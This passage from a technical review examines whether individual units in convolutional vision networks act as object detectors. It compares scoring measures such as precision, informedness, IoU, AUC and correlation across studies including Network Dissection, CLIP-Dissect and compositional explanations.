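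After the softmax, the average rose to about 80% and the goldfinch unit reached 95.2%. The softmax compares all 1,000 output units, so the goldfinch unit can respond strongly to another bird without causing an error, as long as that bird's own unit responds more strongly. The network therefore never needs a fixed threshold for a single unit, even in the output layer. The study kept only correctly classified images, so the correct unit always had the highest activation, which raises the scores after the softmax.

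This control only weakens the argument from perfect precision. It doesn't show that hidden units are generally as good as output units. The best of several thousand hidden units matched a score that is far less exceptional in the output layer, where the average was 5%, compared with below 0.25% for hidden units.

### False alarms above 99%

The other argument against detectors is based on false alarms. Unit 3290, in one of the fully connected layers, had the highest informedness of any unit, 0.91, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that its "false alarm rate" at the best threshold was above 99%, and that no unit had a rate below 96%.

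They define this figure as a false-positive rate, but for unit 3290 it is a false-discovery share, the proportion of images above the threshold that are not monarchs, which they put at more than 99%. It can't be a false-positive rate because the unit's informedness is 0.91. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, and recall is never more than 1, so the false-positive rate can be at most 0.09. They use the term in the same way for unit 1199, where one wrong image among the top 60 gives a false alarm rate of 0.02. The false-positive rate for that unit would be about one in 720,000.

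Read as a false-discovery share, the figure is still slightly too high. The collection has 721,536 − 1,241 = 720,295 images without a monarch label, and at most 9% of them, or about 64,800, can be above the threshold. If all 1,241 monarchs are above it as well, the false-discovery share is

64,800 / (64,800 + 1,241) = 98.1%.

This is the maximum because, at lower recall, the false-positive rate must fall by the same number of percentage points to keep informedness at 0.91, which lowers the share. At 95% recall, for instance, the share would be about 96%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because an informedness of 0.905 would allow only 98.2%.

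The paper also gives a false-discovery share above 99% for unit 1199, which raises the same problem. Since 72 monarch images don't activate this unit, its recall at any threshold above zero is at most 94.2%. With an informedness of 0.82, its false-positive rate is then at most 12.2%, and its false-discovery share at most 98.7%. The figures for both units come from the manuscript that *Vision Research* accepted, and they are inconsistent. The share for unit 1199 may have been calculated from every image with a response above zero, because 120,417 of those 121,586 images, or 99.04%, do not show monarchs. But this is a guess, and the informedness at that threshold would be about 0.77 rather than 0.82.

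The unit's precision is still low after the correction from 99% to 98%, since there could be 52 false alarms for every monarch. The choice between the two error measures matters much more. A unit with a false-positive rate of 99% would respond to almost every photograph without a monarch, whereas unit 3290 stays below its threshold for at least 91% of those photographs and exceeds it for at least 91% of the photographs with monarchs.

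### Rarity and the choice of threshold

Monarchs make up 0.17% of the collection, so a unit with a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 9% has a precision of 1.9%. If monarchs made up half the collection, the same unit would have a precision of 92%.

The low precision is real, because a later layer that received only this unit's response would mostly be responding to pictures of other things. But precision depends on the collection as well as the unit, and high precision is very hard to achieve when the collection has 1,000 classes of similar size.

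Choosing the threshold that maximizes informedness raises the false-discovery share further. Each additional monarch above the threshold raises informedness by 1/1,241, while each additional false alarm lowers it by only 1/720,295. Lowering the threshold therefore increases informedness as long as it adds fewer than 580 false alarms per additional monarch, so the chosen threshold will let in many other images to catch a few more monarchs. A high false-discovery share at that threshold doesn't rule out a stricter one at which the unit catches a reasonable share of monarchs with reasonably few false alarms.

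Unit 1199 would meet the milder standard of more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms if there were a threshold exceeded by at least 621 monarchs and by more monarchs than other images. The reported scores do not show whether one exists, because they cover only strict thresholds, where recall is at most 8%, and loose ones, where precision is at most 4%. Recall at 95% precision, which the study also calculated, is another score for strict thresholds. The study does not give the precision at 50% recall, but its plots of individual responses show a large overlap between monarchs and other images, which makes it doubtful that the unit would pass.

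### Bus units from Network Dissection

To test units that other researchers had explicitly called detectors, Gale and colleagues took all the units that Network Dissection had matched to buses in one layer of each of three networks. They used the first 100 images of each ImageNet class, which gave them 100,000 images. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 images carried a bus label. They singled out one unit per network, as the best match for buses:

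| Network and training images | Unit | IoU with "bus" | Buses in the top 100 | Buses with a response above 0 | Other images with a response above 0 | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 0 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 27 | 100% | 91.4% | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 53 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 0.82 |

The 100 images that most strongly activate the VGG-16 unit include 53 buses, nearly 180 times the 0.3 expected by chance. But the other 47 are not buses, and 247 of the 300 buses fall outside the top 100. The label fits the first GoogLeNet unit even less well. On average, that unit responds about three times as strongly to buses as to other images, but at least 100 photographs of other things activate it more than any bus does.

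The complete tables cover 49 units. The best unit had 58 buses in its top 100 images, three units had more than 50, and nine had none. For 20 of the 49, Gale and colleagues found no bus even among the four example pictures on the Network Dissection website. The units with the highest IoU didn't always have the most buses. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with 58 buses had an IoU of 0.08, while unit 494, with an IoU of 0.11, had none.

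A unit can overlap well with buses and still do badly at classifying images, because Network Dissection gives more weight to large active patches, while a count of images counts each photograph once, however many pixels are active. For example, a unit might be active on 900 bus pixels in each of ten photographs of buses, and on 50 pixels in each of 90 photographs without buses. Two thirds of its active pixels would be on buses, but only a tenth of the photographs that activate it would show one. The results therefore don't prove that the IoUs were wrong, but they do show that an IoU of 0.15 can't support a claim about which photographs contain a bus.

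The change of image collection can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet did no better on ImageNet photographs. It may still have contributed, since two of the networks were trained on scenes, where a bus is typically one object in a street, while ImageNet photographs are usually close views of a single object.

Precision also makes some of these units look worse than informedness would. The tables don't include informedness, but a minimum can be calculated from the shares of images that produced any response. One of the VGG-16 units with the lowest IoU, 0.04, responded to 93.7% of the buses and 22.3% of the other images, so its informedness is at least 0.71. It therefore distinguishes buses from most other things fairly well, even though only eight of its top 100 images were buses.

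### Whether the labels fit the units

Gale and colleagues judged units by the images' labels, and each ImageNet photograph has only one. Some of the 47 "errors" in the VGG-16 unit's top 100 may therefore be street scenes that contain a bus. It is conceivable that 22 of them are, which would raise the unit's precision to 75%. Recall at perfect precision is even more sensitive to missing labels, because a single unlabelled monarch near the top of the list is enough to limit a unit's score. The risk is smaller for AlexNet because the study discarded images that the network misclassified. If a monarch dominated a photograph labelled as a flower, AlexNet would probably have classified it as a monarch, and the study would have excluded it.

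Missing labels can't explain the false alarms at lower thresholds. Unit 1199 responds to 120,417 photographs without a monarch label. If they all contained monarchs, ImageNet would have nearly 100 unlabelled monarchs for each labelled one.

The objection is much stronger when the labels are narrower than what a unit detects. If a unit responded to every dog and to nothing else, and was scored against one of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, it would have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 119/999, or 12%, assuming classes of equal size. Its informedness would be 0.88, one of the best in the study, but 99.2% of the images above its threshold would count as false alarms. Its recall at perfect precision would probably be close to zero, because another breed would soon appear among its strongest responses. A perfect dog detector would therefore look like one of the failures that Gale and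 colleagues report. Because they scored AlexNet's units against single classes, their results can't rule out detectors for broad categories. This matters most for conv5, where Zhou and colleagues had counted 15 dog units in an ImageNet network.

Detecting butterflies in general would not explain the monarch unit's false positives. If at least 96% of the images above its best threshold are not monarchs, there must be roughly 26,000 images above it. No ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training images, so a category that included all of these images would have to span about 20 classes, which is too many for butterflies. The numbers fit better with Gale and colleagues' description of the unit as responding to some unknown features that occur more often in monarchs than in other classes. Detecting buses in general would not explain the bus units' false positives either, because the test already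 combined all three bus classes, but some of these units may respond to large vehicles in general.

A unit may also detect a category narrower than the label. A unit for red double-deckers, for example, would miss most buses but have high precision, so its low recall would be weak evidence against it being a detector. In the bus test, however, precision was low even among the top 100 images.

### An airplane unit and tests on single objects

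In 2020, Bau and colleagues also tested a hidden unit on whole images and came to the opposite conclusion from Gale and colleagues, whose study they did not refer to. They used unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16 to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes, airliners and warplanes, from the other classes. This unit had matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. An image counted as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. The balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 85.6%, which they present as further verification that the unit detects airplanes.

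Informedness equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the airplane unit has an informedness of 0.71. The monarch unit that Gale and colleagues reject has an informedness of 0.82 (a balanced accuracy of 91%), and unit 3290 has 0.91 (95.5%). On the only measure the two studies share, the airplane unit, presented as a success, scores lower than both of these units, which were presented as failures.

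The unit's precision would be low too. The two airplane classes make up about 0.2% of ImageNet. If the unit makes errors equally often on airplanes and on other images, its recall is 85.6% and its false-positive rate 14.4%, so only about 1.2% of the images above its threshold show airplanes. Bau and colleagues plot its responses to 1,000 airplane images and 1,000 others, a sample in which about 86% of the images above the threshold would show airplanes. The two groups of researchers thus disagree more about whether a detector has to work when its object is rare than about what units do.

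The airplane result is still informative because the network had no airplane label in training and learned from a different collection of photographs. A unit that responded only to the runways in its training images would be unlikely to do this well on ImageNet. But the test doesn't rule out that the unit responds to pale, elongated shapes against the sky.

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) had already tested convolutional units with a method that avoids several of these difficulties. They objected to judging a unit only by the images that activate it most, and required a grandmother cell to have both high precision and high recall.

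They used PASCAL, a collection of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around every object from 20 classes. They gave AlexNet the contents of the boxes instead of whole photographs, so an unlabelled bus elsewhere in the picture couldn't cause a false alarm, and the background had much less influence. For each of the 256 units in conv5, they took the highest value in its map, ranked the boxes by it and calculated the average precision. This summarises precision over all levels of recall, including the middle range that the scores for the monarch unit leave out.

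For most classes, the precision of even the five best units dropped considerably at modest levels of recall. Agrawal and colleagues found units resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. These exceptions are the best evidence from the classification tests that single convolutional units can come close to detecting an object class. But the test was much easier than ImageNet. If the 20 classes were equally common, each would make up 5% of the boxes. The imaginary bus unit, which has a precision of 8% when one image in 1,000 contains a bus, would then have a precision of 83%.

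They also measured how many units it takes to recognize each class. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by their weights and trained new classifiers on only the top few. One unit reached half of the full performance for people, and two did so for cats, dogs and television sets. Buses needed 10 and sofas 25. Reaching 90% of the full performance took 15 units for people, 40 for buses and 100 for sofas. Even for people, the class with the most detector-like units, a single unit performed well below the full layer.

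## Testing the measures themselves

The monarch unit has an informedness of 0.82, but its precision at the same threshold is at most 4%. Whether it counts as a detector therefore depends on the measure, and the measures themselves need testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 of them.

### One form for most scores

Most scores can be written in the same form. For a given set of images, a unit and a proposed label, one list of numbers, *a*, holds the unit's activation for each image. A second list, *c*, holds 1 for each image that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. The score is a function *s*(*a*, *c*) that compares the two lists. Studies differ in the function, in who or what supplies *c*, in which images they use, and in whether the entries stand for whole images or single pixels.

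Nineteen studies fit this form. In Network Dissection, the entries are pixels, *c* comes from outlines drawn by people, and the function is IoU. In the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, the entries are whole images, *c* comes from paid workers, and the function is precision among the top 60 images.

If a threshold turns a neuron's activations into ones and zeros, precision, recall and IoU can all be computed from three counts: the images that activate the neuron, the images that have the label, and the images in both groups.

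Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity rather than the other way round. This report uses both terms as defined earlier.

Two other measures need no threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random image with the label activates the unit more than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. Correlation is the average of (*a*ᵢ − μ_a)(*c*ᵢ − μ_c) over all images, divided by the product of the standard deviations of *a* and *c*. It is 1 if the activation rises and falls exactly with the label and 0 if there is no linear relation.

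Imagine 1,000 images, of which 400 show animals, 100 of them dogs and 20 of those black dogs. A unit is active on all the dogs and on nothing else. Three labels for it would get these scores:

| Label | Precision | Recall | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Black dog | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

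The unit has perfect precision for both "dog" and "animal", because every image that activates it shows an animal. It also has perfect recall for both "dog" and "black dog", because every black dog activates it. Its AUC is only slightly lower for "black dog" than for "dog", and the difference shrinks as the concept gets rarer. If the same 100 dogs were in a collection of 100,000 images, the AUC for "black dog" would be 0.9996, while its IoU would still be 0.20.

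### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into checks that work without any knowledge of what the labels mean.

1. Take a unit and the label that fits it best.
2. For the missing-labels check, delete the label from each image that has it with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
3. For the extra-labels check, give the label to random other images until about twice as many have it. This imitates a label that is too broad.
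4. Calculate the score again and note whether it has dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A measure passes if its score drops for more than 90% of units in both checks. They used eight sets of real units from vision and language networks, including the last hidden layers of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. They also simulated ideal units that match a concept perfectly, with the concept present in anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. The table shows how often the score dropped:

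| Measure | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 60% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60% | 70.4% | 69.7% |

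IoU is one of only five measures that pass. The others are correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU) and one version of the area under the precision-recall curve. Agrawal and colleagues used average precision, which is another version of that area. It is a borderline case because it fails only for ideal units whose concept appears in about half of the images. This hardly affects their result, which involved 20 classes.

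Most failures occur because the concept is rare. For an ideal unit whose concept appears in a share γ of the images, deleting half the concept's labels lowers balanced accuracy by γ/(2(2 − γ)). If the concept appears in one image in 1,000, the drop is 0.00025, which is too small to notice. IoU drops by 0.5 however rare the concept is.

These results affect both sides of the dispute. Zhou and colleagues' top-60 precision can't show that a label is narrow enough, and the balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues used for their airplane unit can't show that a label is broad enough. Gale and colleagues' informedness has the same limit as balanced accuracy because it is the same measure on a different scale.

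IoU passed less convincingly than the averages suggest. For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, its score dropped in only 57% of cases when half the labels were missing. This is probably because these units were active on far fewer images than had the label, which makes IoU almost the same as recall. Its near-perfect results for the two hidden layers also partly result from how the test was set up, because the "best" label there was defined as the one with the highest IoU.

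The lamp unit from the discussion of Network Dissection shows that IoU can respond unevenly to changes in the labels. The unit is active on 50 pixels, and 22 of these are among the 500 labeled as lamp, so its IoU is 0.042. Deleting half the lamp labels lowers this only to 0.038, but doubling the labels at random lowers it to 0.023. IoU would therefore fall much more if the label were too broad for this unit than if it were too narrow.

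Real categories are not random subsets, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on the output units of a vision transformer, using broader and narrower terms from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. When they replaced a class with the next broader category, precision never dropped, while IoU dropped for 99.8% of units.

In a further test, they used each measure to score every pairing of an output unit with a label. They then rated the measures by how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, with 1 as a perfect rating. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels, precision, IoU and correlation all rated above 0.99. When they added 400 broader categories, correlation fell to 0.94, IoU to 0.88 and precision to 0.08. Across ten such tests on vision and language models, correlation did best, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 for IoU.

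Cosine similarity came a close second, but it has a flaw that neither check reveals. When Oikarinen and colleagues added a constant to every activation in one network, which doesn't change what the units respond to, cosine similarity's rating fell from 0.90 to 0.04. They stress that passing the checks is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient.

### Whether a label holds on new images

Even a good measure gives only an estimate, since researchers calculate it from a sample of images. Yan and colleagues prove how far off the estimate can be. They treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse, where researchers search for a concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. The usual theory of how results carry over to new data therefore also applies to labelling.

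Their theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, the scores of all labels on the list are within *r* of their true values at the same time. The label that wins on the sample can therefore be at most 2*r* worse than the best label on the list. For IoU calculated over whole images,

r = √( ln(2*m*/δ) / (2*u*) ),

where *m* is the number of labels on the list and *u* the number of images that activate the unit, have the label, or both.

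With the 1,197 concepts in Broden, δ at 5% and *u* at 500, *r* is about 0.10. The winning label's true IoU could then be up to 0.21 below the best label's, a very weak guarantee when an IoU of 0.04 counts as a match. Reducing the possible gap to 0.04 would take about 13,500 such images. The bound covers the worst case, so typical errors are smaller. It also assumes that data points are independent, but neighbouring pixels in Network Dissection are not.

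Recall depends only on the images that have the label. ImageNet's validation set has 50 per class, so the theorem guarantees a unit's recall for a single class only to within 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. AUC has a similar problem with rare concepts. In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled fastest, although it fails both of the label checks. Accuracy is stable for a rare concept largely because almost any label scores close to 100%.

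The theorem also assumes that the new images come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover switching datasets, such as Ramaswamy and colleagues' move from ADE to Pascal.

Within one collection, Yan and colleagues used the 100 random samples mentioned earlier to record how often each unit got its most common label and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the samples.

| Network | Most common label, Network Dissection | Most common label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect |
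|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Even on ResNet-50, about one sample in five gave a label other than the most common one. On ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection's most common label appeared in just over a quarter of the samples. The method's advantage in stability on ResNet-50 therefore does not hold for all convolutional networks.

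Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels instead of one. Their procedure adds labels, starting with the most frequent, until they account for 95 of the 100 samples. They also prove a lower limit on the probability that this set includes the right concept, provided that the concept is on the list and scores higher than every other by a fixed margin. The margin requirement is a problem because a unit's label is most likely to change when several concepts score about equally well. The proof also treats the samples as independent, although they all come from the same collection and share its gaps.

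### Labels without masks

CLIP-Dissect, the method in the comparison above, doesn't need outlines or a fixed list of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built it on CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar if the phrase suits the picture. The method has three steps:

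1. CLIP rates how well every word on a list suits every image. The standard list is the 20,000 most common English words, and the images need no labels.
2. The program records the unit's average activation over its whole map for each image.
3. It picks the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations.

For the last step, let *B* be the images that activate the unit most. The score of a word *t* is

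ln p(*t* | *B*) − λ ln p(*t*),

where p(*t* | *B*) is the probability that *t* suits all of these images, and p(*t*) is its average for the images of all units in the layer. The second term lowers the score of words that suit almost any unit, and λ sets how strongly it does so. In practice, only the top 100 images count. Out of 50,000 validation images, that is 0.2%, so a label from CLIP-Dissect has the same blind spots as one that a person gives after looking at top images. In the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, a measure of this type was a borderline case that often failed to notice extra labels.

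Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units because their correct names are known. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, 95% of the labels were exactly right. On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, they compared it with Network Dissection for the 267 classes whose names are in Broden, the source of Network Dissection's labels. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these units correctly and Network Dissection 44%. Network Dissection's errors here are a reason to doubt its labels for hidden units, although scene names, which apply to whole images, don't suit its pixel masks particularly well.

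Output units are an easy test for CLIP-Dissect because each one is assigned a named class in training. Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels for 500 randomly chosen units were a good match in only 65.5% of cases.

A large vocabulary solves the problem of missing words, and with a vision-language model nobody has to outline thousands of objects. But CLIP-Dissect doesn't use the activation map to locate where in a picture a unit is active, so it can't separate a lamp from the table beneath it unless some pictures show one without the other. The labels also depend on what CLIP associates with a picture. Oikarinen and Weng ran the method on CIFAR-100, a collection without dogs or birds, and it still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units in the output layer and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The method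 can therefore name an object that none of the pictures contain, and for a hidden unit, which has no known correct label, nobody could tell whether such an inference was right.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate new labels for a unit. The search begins with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five whose images activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Given these names and their scores, the language model generates a new concept of one to three words. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation for them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates one more concept that summarizes the best three, and the method returns the concept with the highest score.

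For one unit, the search started with the labels "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final labels were not in the original list of class names. The method is a form of activation maximization that searches through phrases instead of pixels. It therefore looks for whatever activates the unit most, and Zaigrajew and colleagues note that it may follow only one of the several things a polysemantic unit responds to. It also fails if the generator can't draw the concept, as with the abstract label "weighted axis".

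The CoSy benchmark tests a unit's label by generating pictures of it and comparing the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. On this benchmark, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 over six networks, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE and CoSy used the same image generator, so LINE may have found phrases that suit this generator in particular. When LINE used a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

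AUC is one of the measures that fail the missing-labels check, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge. An AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of ordinary photographs, or 5,000 in a collection of 100,000, activate the unit more than a picture of the label does. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between a unit's activations and a vision-language model's estimate of how well each photograph fits the label. LINE was best overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. For convolutional networks trained on Places365, an older method called Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE.

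A more direct test used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the response of the corresponding unit almost to zero. Such edits can rule out that the unit was responding to the scenery, which measuring overlap with a mask can't fully do. But the editor sometimes leaves the object in place or adds artefacts. And when it removes a train, it also removes the smoke and the wheels, so the unit may have been responding to only one of these.

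### What a good score establishes

The best available test of a label combines a measure that passes both checks with human judgements of images from the unit's whole range. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, using correlation as the measure. Asking people about every image would have cost about $600 per label. Instead, the researchers mainly showed people the images that a vision-language model predicted would matter most, then gave these images less weight to correct for the selection.

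The workers made mistakes on about 13% of images. At that rate, a concept that appears in one image in 1,000 would get about 130 false sightings for every real one. The researchers therefore combined two workers' answers for each image with the vision-language model's estimate. The whole study of 1,000 labels cost $720.

For 100 random units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the best of five methods reached an average correlation of 0.21, or 0.18 without the model's estimates. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.18 with the estimates and 0.15 without them. Newer methods based on large language models did no better, probably in part because they describe only the strongest responses. Network Dissection was excluded because it had done poorly in an earlier automatic comparison. Its concepts include few of the animal species that matter in a network trained on ImageNet.

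A correlation can be translated into more familiar terms. For a rare concept and a unit that is either on or off, it is approximately

√(precision × recall).

The imaginary bus unit from the beginning, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 8%, has a correlation of 0.27. A typical hidden unit has a lower correlation with its best single label, 0.21. A unit would need a correlation above about 0.5 to have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Graded activations and errors in the workers' answers both lower the correlation, so 0.21 probably understates how well these units separate their concepts from other things, but it is still far below what the word "detector" suggests.

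High precision among a unit's top images means that the label usually fits when the unit is very active. A high AUC or informedness means that images with the label activate the unit more than most other images do. Only a high IoU or correlation justifies the stronger claim that the unit and the label coincide, and that a much broader or narrower label would fit less well. These conclusions hold only for images like those in the test.

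No score of this kind can show that the unit responds to the object itself, because the score depends only on the two lists of numbers. Suppose 100 images show buses, and large windows are visible in 95 of them and in five pictures of trains. A unit that responded only to large windows would have a precision and a recall of 95% for "bus", and an IoU of 0.90. To find out whether the unit detects buses or windows, one would need pictures of buses with covered windows.

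## Describing a unit by several concepts and by its weaker responses

The label "bus" fits a unit that responds to large windows fairly well, but "bus or train" fits better. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore replaced Network Dissection's single label with a logical formula of several concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They took the masks from ADE, which has 1,105 concepts, and counted a unit as active on its top 0.5% of values, as before.

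### Building a formula

A formula defines a mask just as a single concept does. OR merges two masks, AND keeps only the pixels that are in both, and AND NOT removes the second mask from the first. The program can therefore calculate an IoU for any formula, but there are billions of formulas with only three concepts, too many to try one by one. Mu and Andreas used beam search, a shortcut that follows only the most promising candidates:

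1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each operator, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best of these and repeat until the formulas reach the length limit.

Suppose the images have 10,000 pixels and a unit is active on 50 of them. The search might then proceed like this:

| Formula | Pixels that fit | Active pixels that fit | IoU |
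|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 100 | 24 | 24/126 = 0.19 |
| Water OR river | 140 | 36 | 36/154 = 0.23 |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 80 | 33 | 33/97 = 0.34 |

"River" adds 40 pixels, of which 12 are active. "NOT blue" removes three active pixels, but it also removes 57 inactive ones.

Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU if the ratio of active to inactive pixels among those it adds is higher than the current IoU. This is easy when the current IoU is low. At 0.059, the average that Mu and Andreas found for single concepts, a concept can enter a unit's formula even if the unit is active on only about 5.6% of the pixels the concept adds.

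### What the formulas describe

Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, and longer formulas added little. Unit 106 had one of the larger gains. Its best single concept, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05. Three concepts raised this to 0.12, and ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings, so it would be wrong to call the unit a bullring detector.

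Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand:

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things related in meaning | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
| Things that look alike but are otherwise unrelated | 28 | "Cradle OR bus OR fire escape", which all have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |
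| At least some unrelated things | 40 | Indoor sports halls and windmills |

The 28 units in the second row support the sceptics' view. Network Dissection would name such a unit after one object, although it responds to a shape that several objects share. ADE has no masks for vertical rails, so the only sign that a unit responds to them is the odd combination of objects in its formula. The 50 units in the first row better support the idea of detectors, at least for categories broader than a single label. But things related in meaning often look alike too. Most sports grounds are flat areas with painted lines, so a formula that lists them can't show whether the unit responds to sports grounds or to the lines.

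Even the long formulas describe most units poorly. If a unit's pixel precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.099 means that both are about 18%.

### The classifier's accuracy and errors

Mu and Andreas also measured how often the network was right on images that activated a given unit. Accuracy was higher for units with a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31, and the correlation became stronger as the formulas got longer. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units, and it doesn't show that these units make the network more accurate. A unit that outlines auditoriums well may just be active on scenes that are easy to recognise. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the units with the best formulas responded to superficial cues such as the word "nobody".

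The formulas also helped Mu and Andreas find errors. The last convolutional layer is close to the output, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit contributes to that class. The unit for water that isn't blue was one of the main contributors to "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". A unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". This worked with igloos of various sizes and positions, unless they were too small.

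Nobody would have predicted these errors from a label such as "water". However, a NeurIPS reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) called the examples tantalizing but noted the lack of large-scale measurements. Changing a picture also affects many units at once, so the examples don't prove that the unit in question caused the error. The blue water also misled several other networks trained on Places365, which Mu and Andreas attribute to a bias in the training images.

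### Longer formulas score higher by construction

The best score can't fall when the search allows longer formulas, because the shorter ones are still available. With 1,105 concepts, each step of the search also tries about 33,000 candidates, so a few will fit better by luck. More importantly, a unit that responds to three unrelated things can get a good score from a formula that lists all three, so a high IoU for "A OR B OR C" is not evidence that the unit detects A.

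The same problem affects another result. Fifteen units had "pool table" as their best single concept, while no two units had the same ten-concept formula. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units are specialized. But there are so many possible formulas that even two nearly identical units would usually get different ones.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, attribute the higher IoU of longer formulas to this effect of length. They compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on several other scores, two of which count whole images. One, a kind of image recall, is the share of images containing something that fits the label in which the unit is active on that thing. The other, a kind of image precision, is the share of images activating the unit in which at least some of the activity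 falls on something that fits the label.

| Network and training images | IoU, one concept → three | Image recall | Image precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 58% → 53% | 14% → 14% |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 32% → 22% | 25% → 24% |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 52% → 51% | 5% → 9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.04 → 0.05 | 36% → 28% | 13% → 13% |
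| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.03 → 0.04 | 35% → 28% | 13% → 10% |

The formulas matched the active areas better, with a higher IoU in all five networks, but they did not match the right images better. Image recall was lower in all five networks, and image precision improved only in DenseNet-161.

These two columns are also some of the most direct evidence on class detection, because they count images rather than pixels. In at least three quarters of the images that strongly activate a typical unit, none of the activity overlaps any concept in its formula. These figures are averages, and individual units may do much better. But in the ResNet-18 trained on Places365, image precision had a standard deviation of 15 points, so units above 50% must be uncommon.

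La Rosa and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks. It found mostly lists of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The formulas about sports grounds or bathrooms found in trained networks therefore reflect something those networks have learned. However, this control doesn't show how much of the rise in IoU comes from the formulas' length alone.

### Finding the best formula

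Beam search can miss the best formula, as another NeurIPS referee warned in 2020. It discards a concept that scores poorly at first, even if the concept would be useful when combined with a later one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of a given length, provided that each concept appears only once and the formula grows by one concept at a time.

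Their method splits the IoU into parts:

IoU = (*I*₁ + *I*₂) / (*A* + *E*₁ + *E*₂).

*A* is the number of active pixels, *I* is the number of active pixels that fit the formula, and *E* is the number of inactive pixels that fit it. The subscript 1 stands for pixels with exactly one label and 2 for pixels with several. In the water example, 33 active and 47 inactive pixels fit the last formula, so its IoU is 33/(50 + 47).

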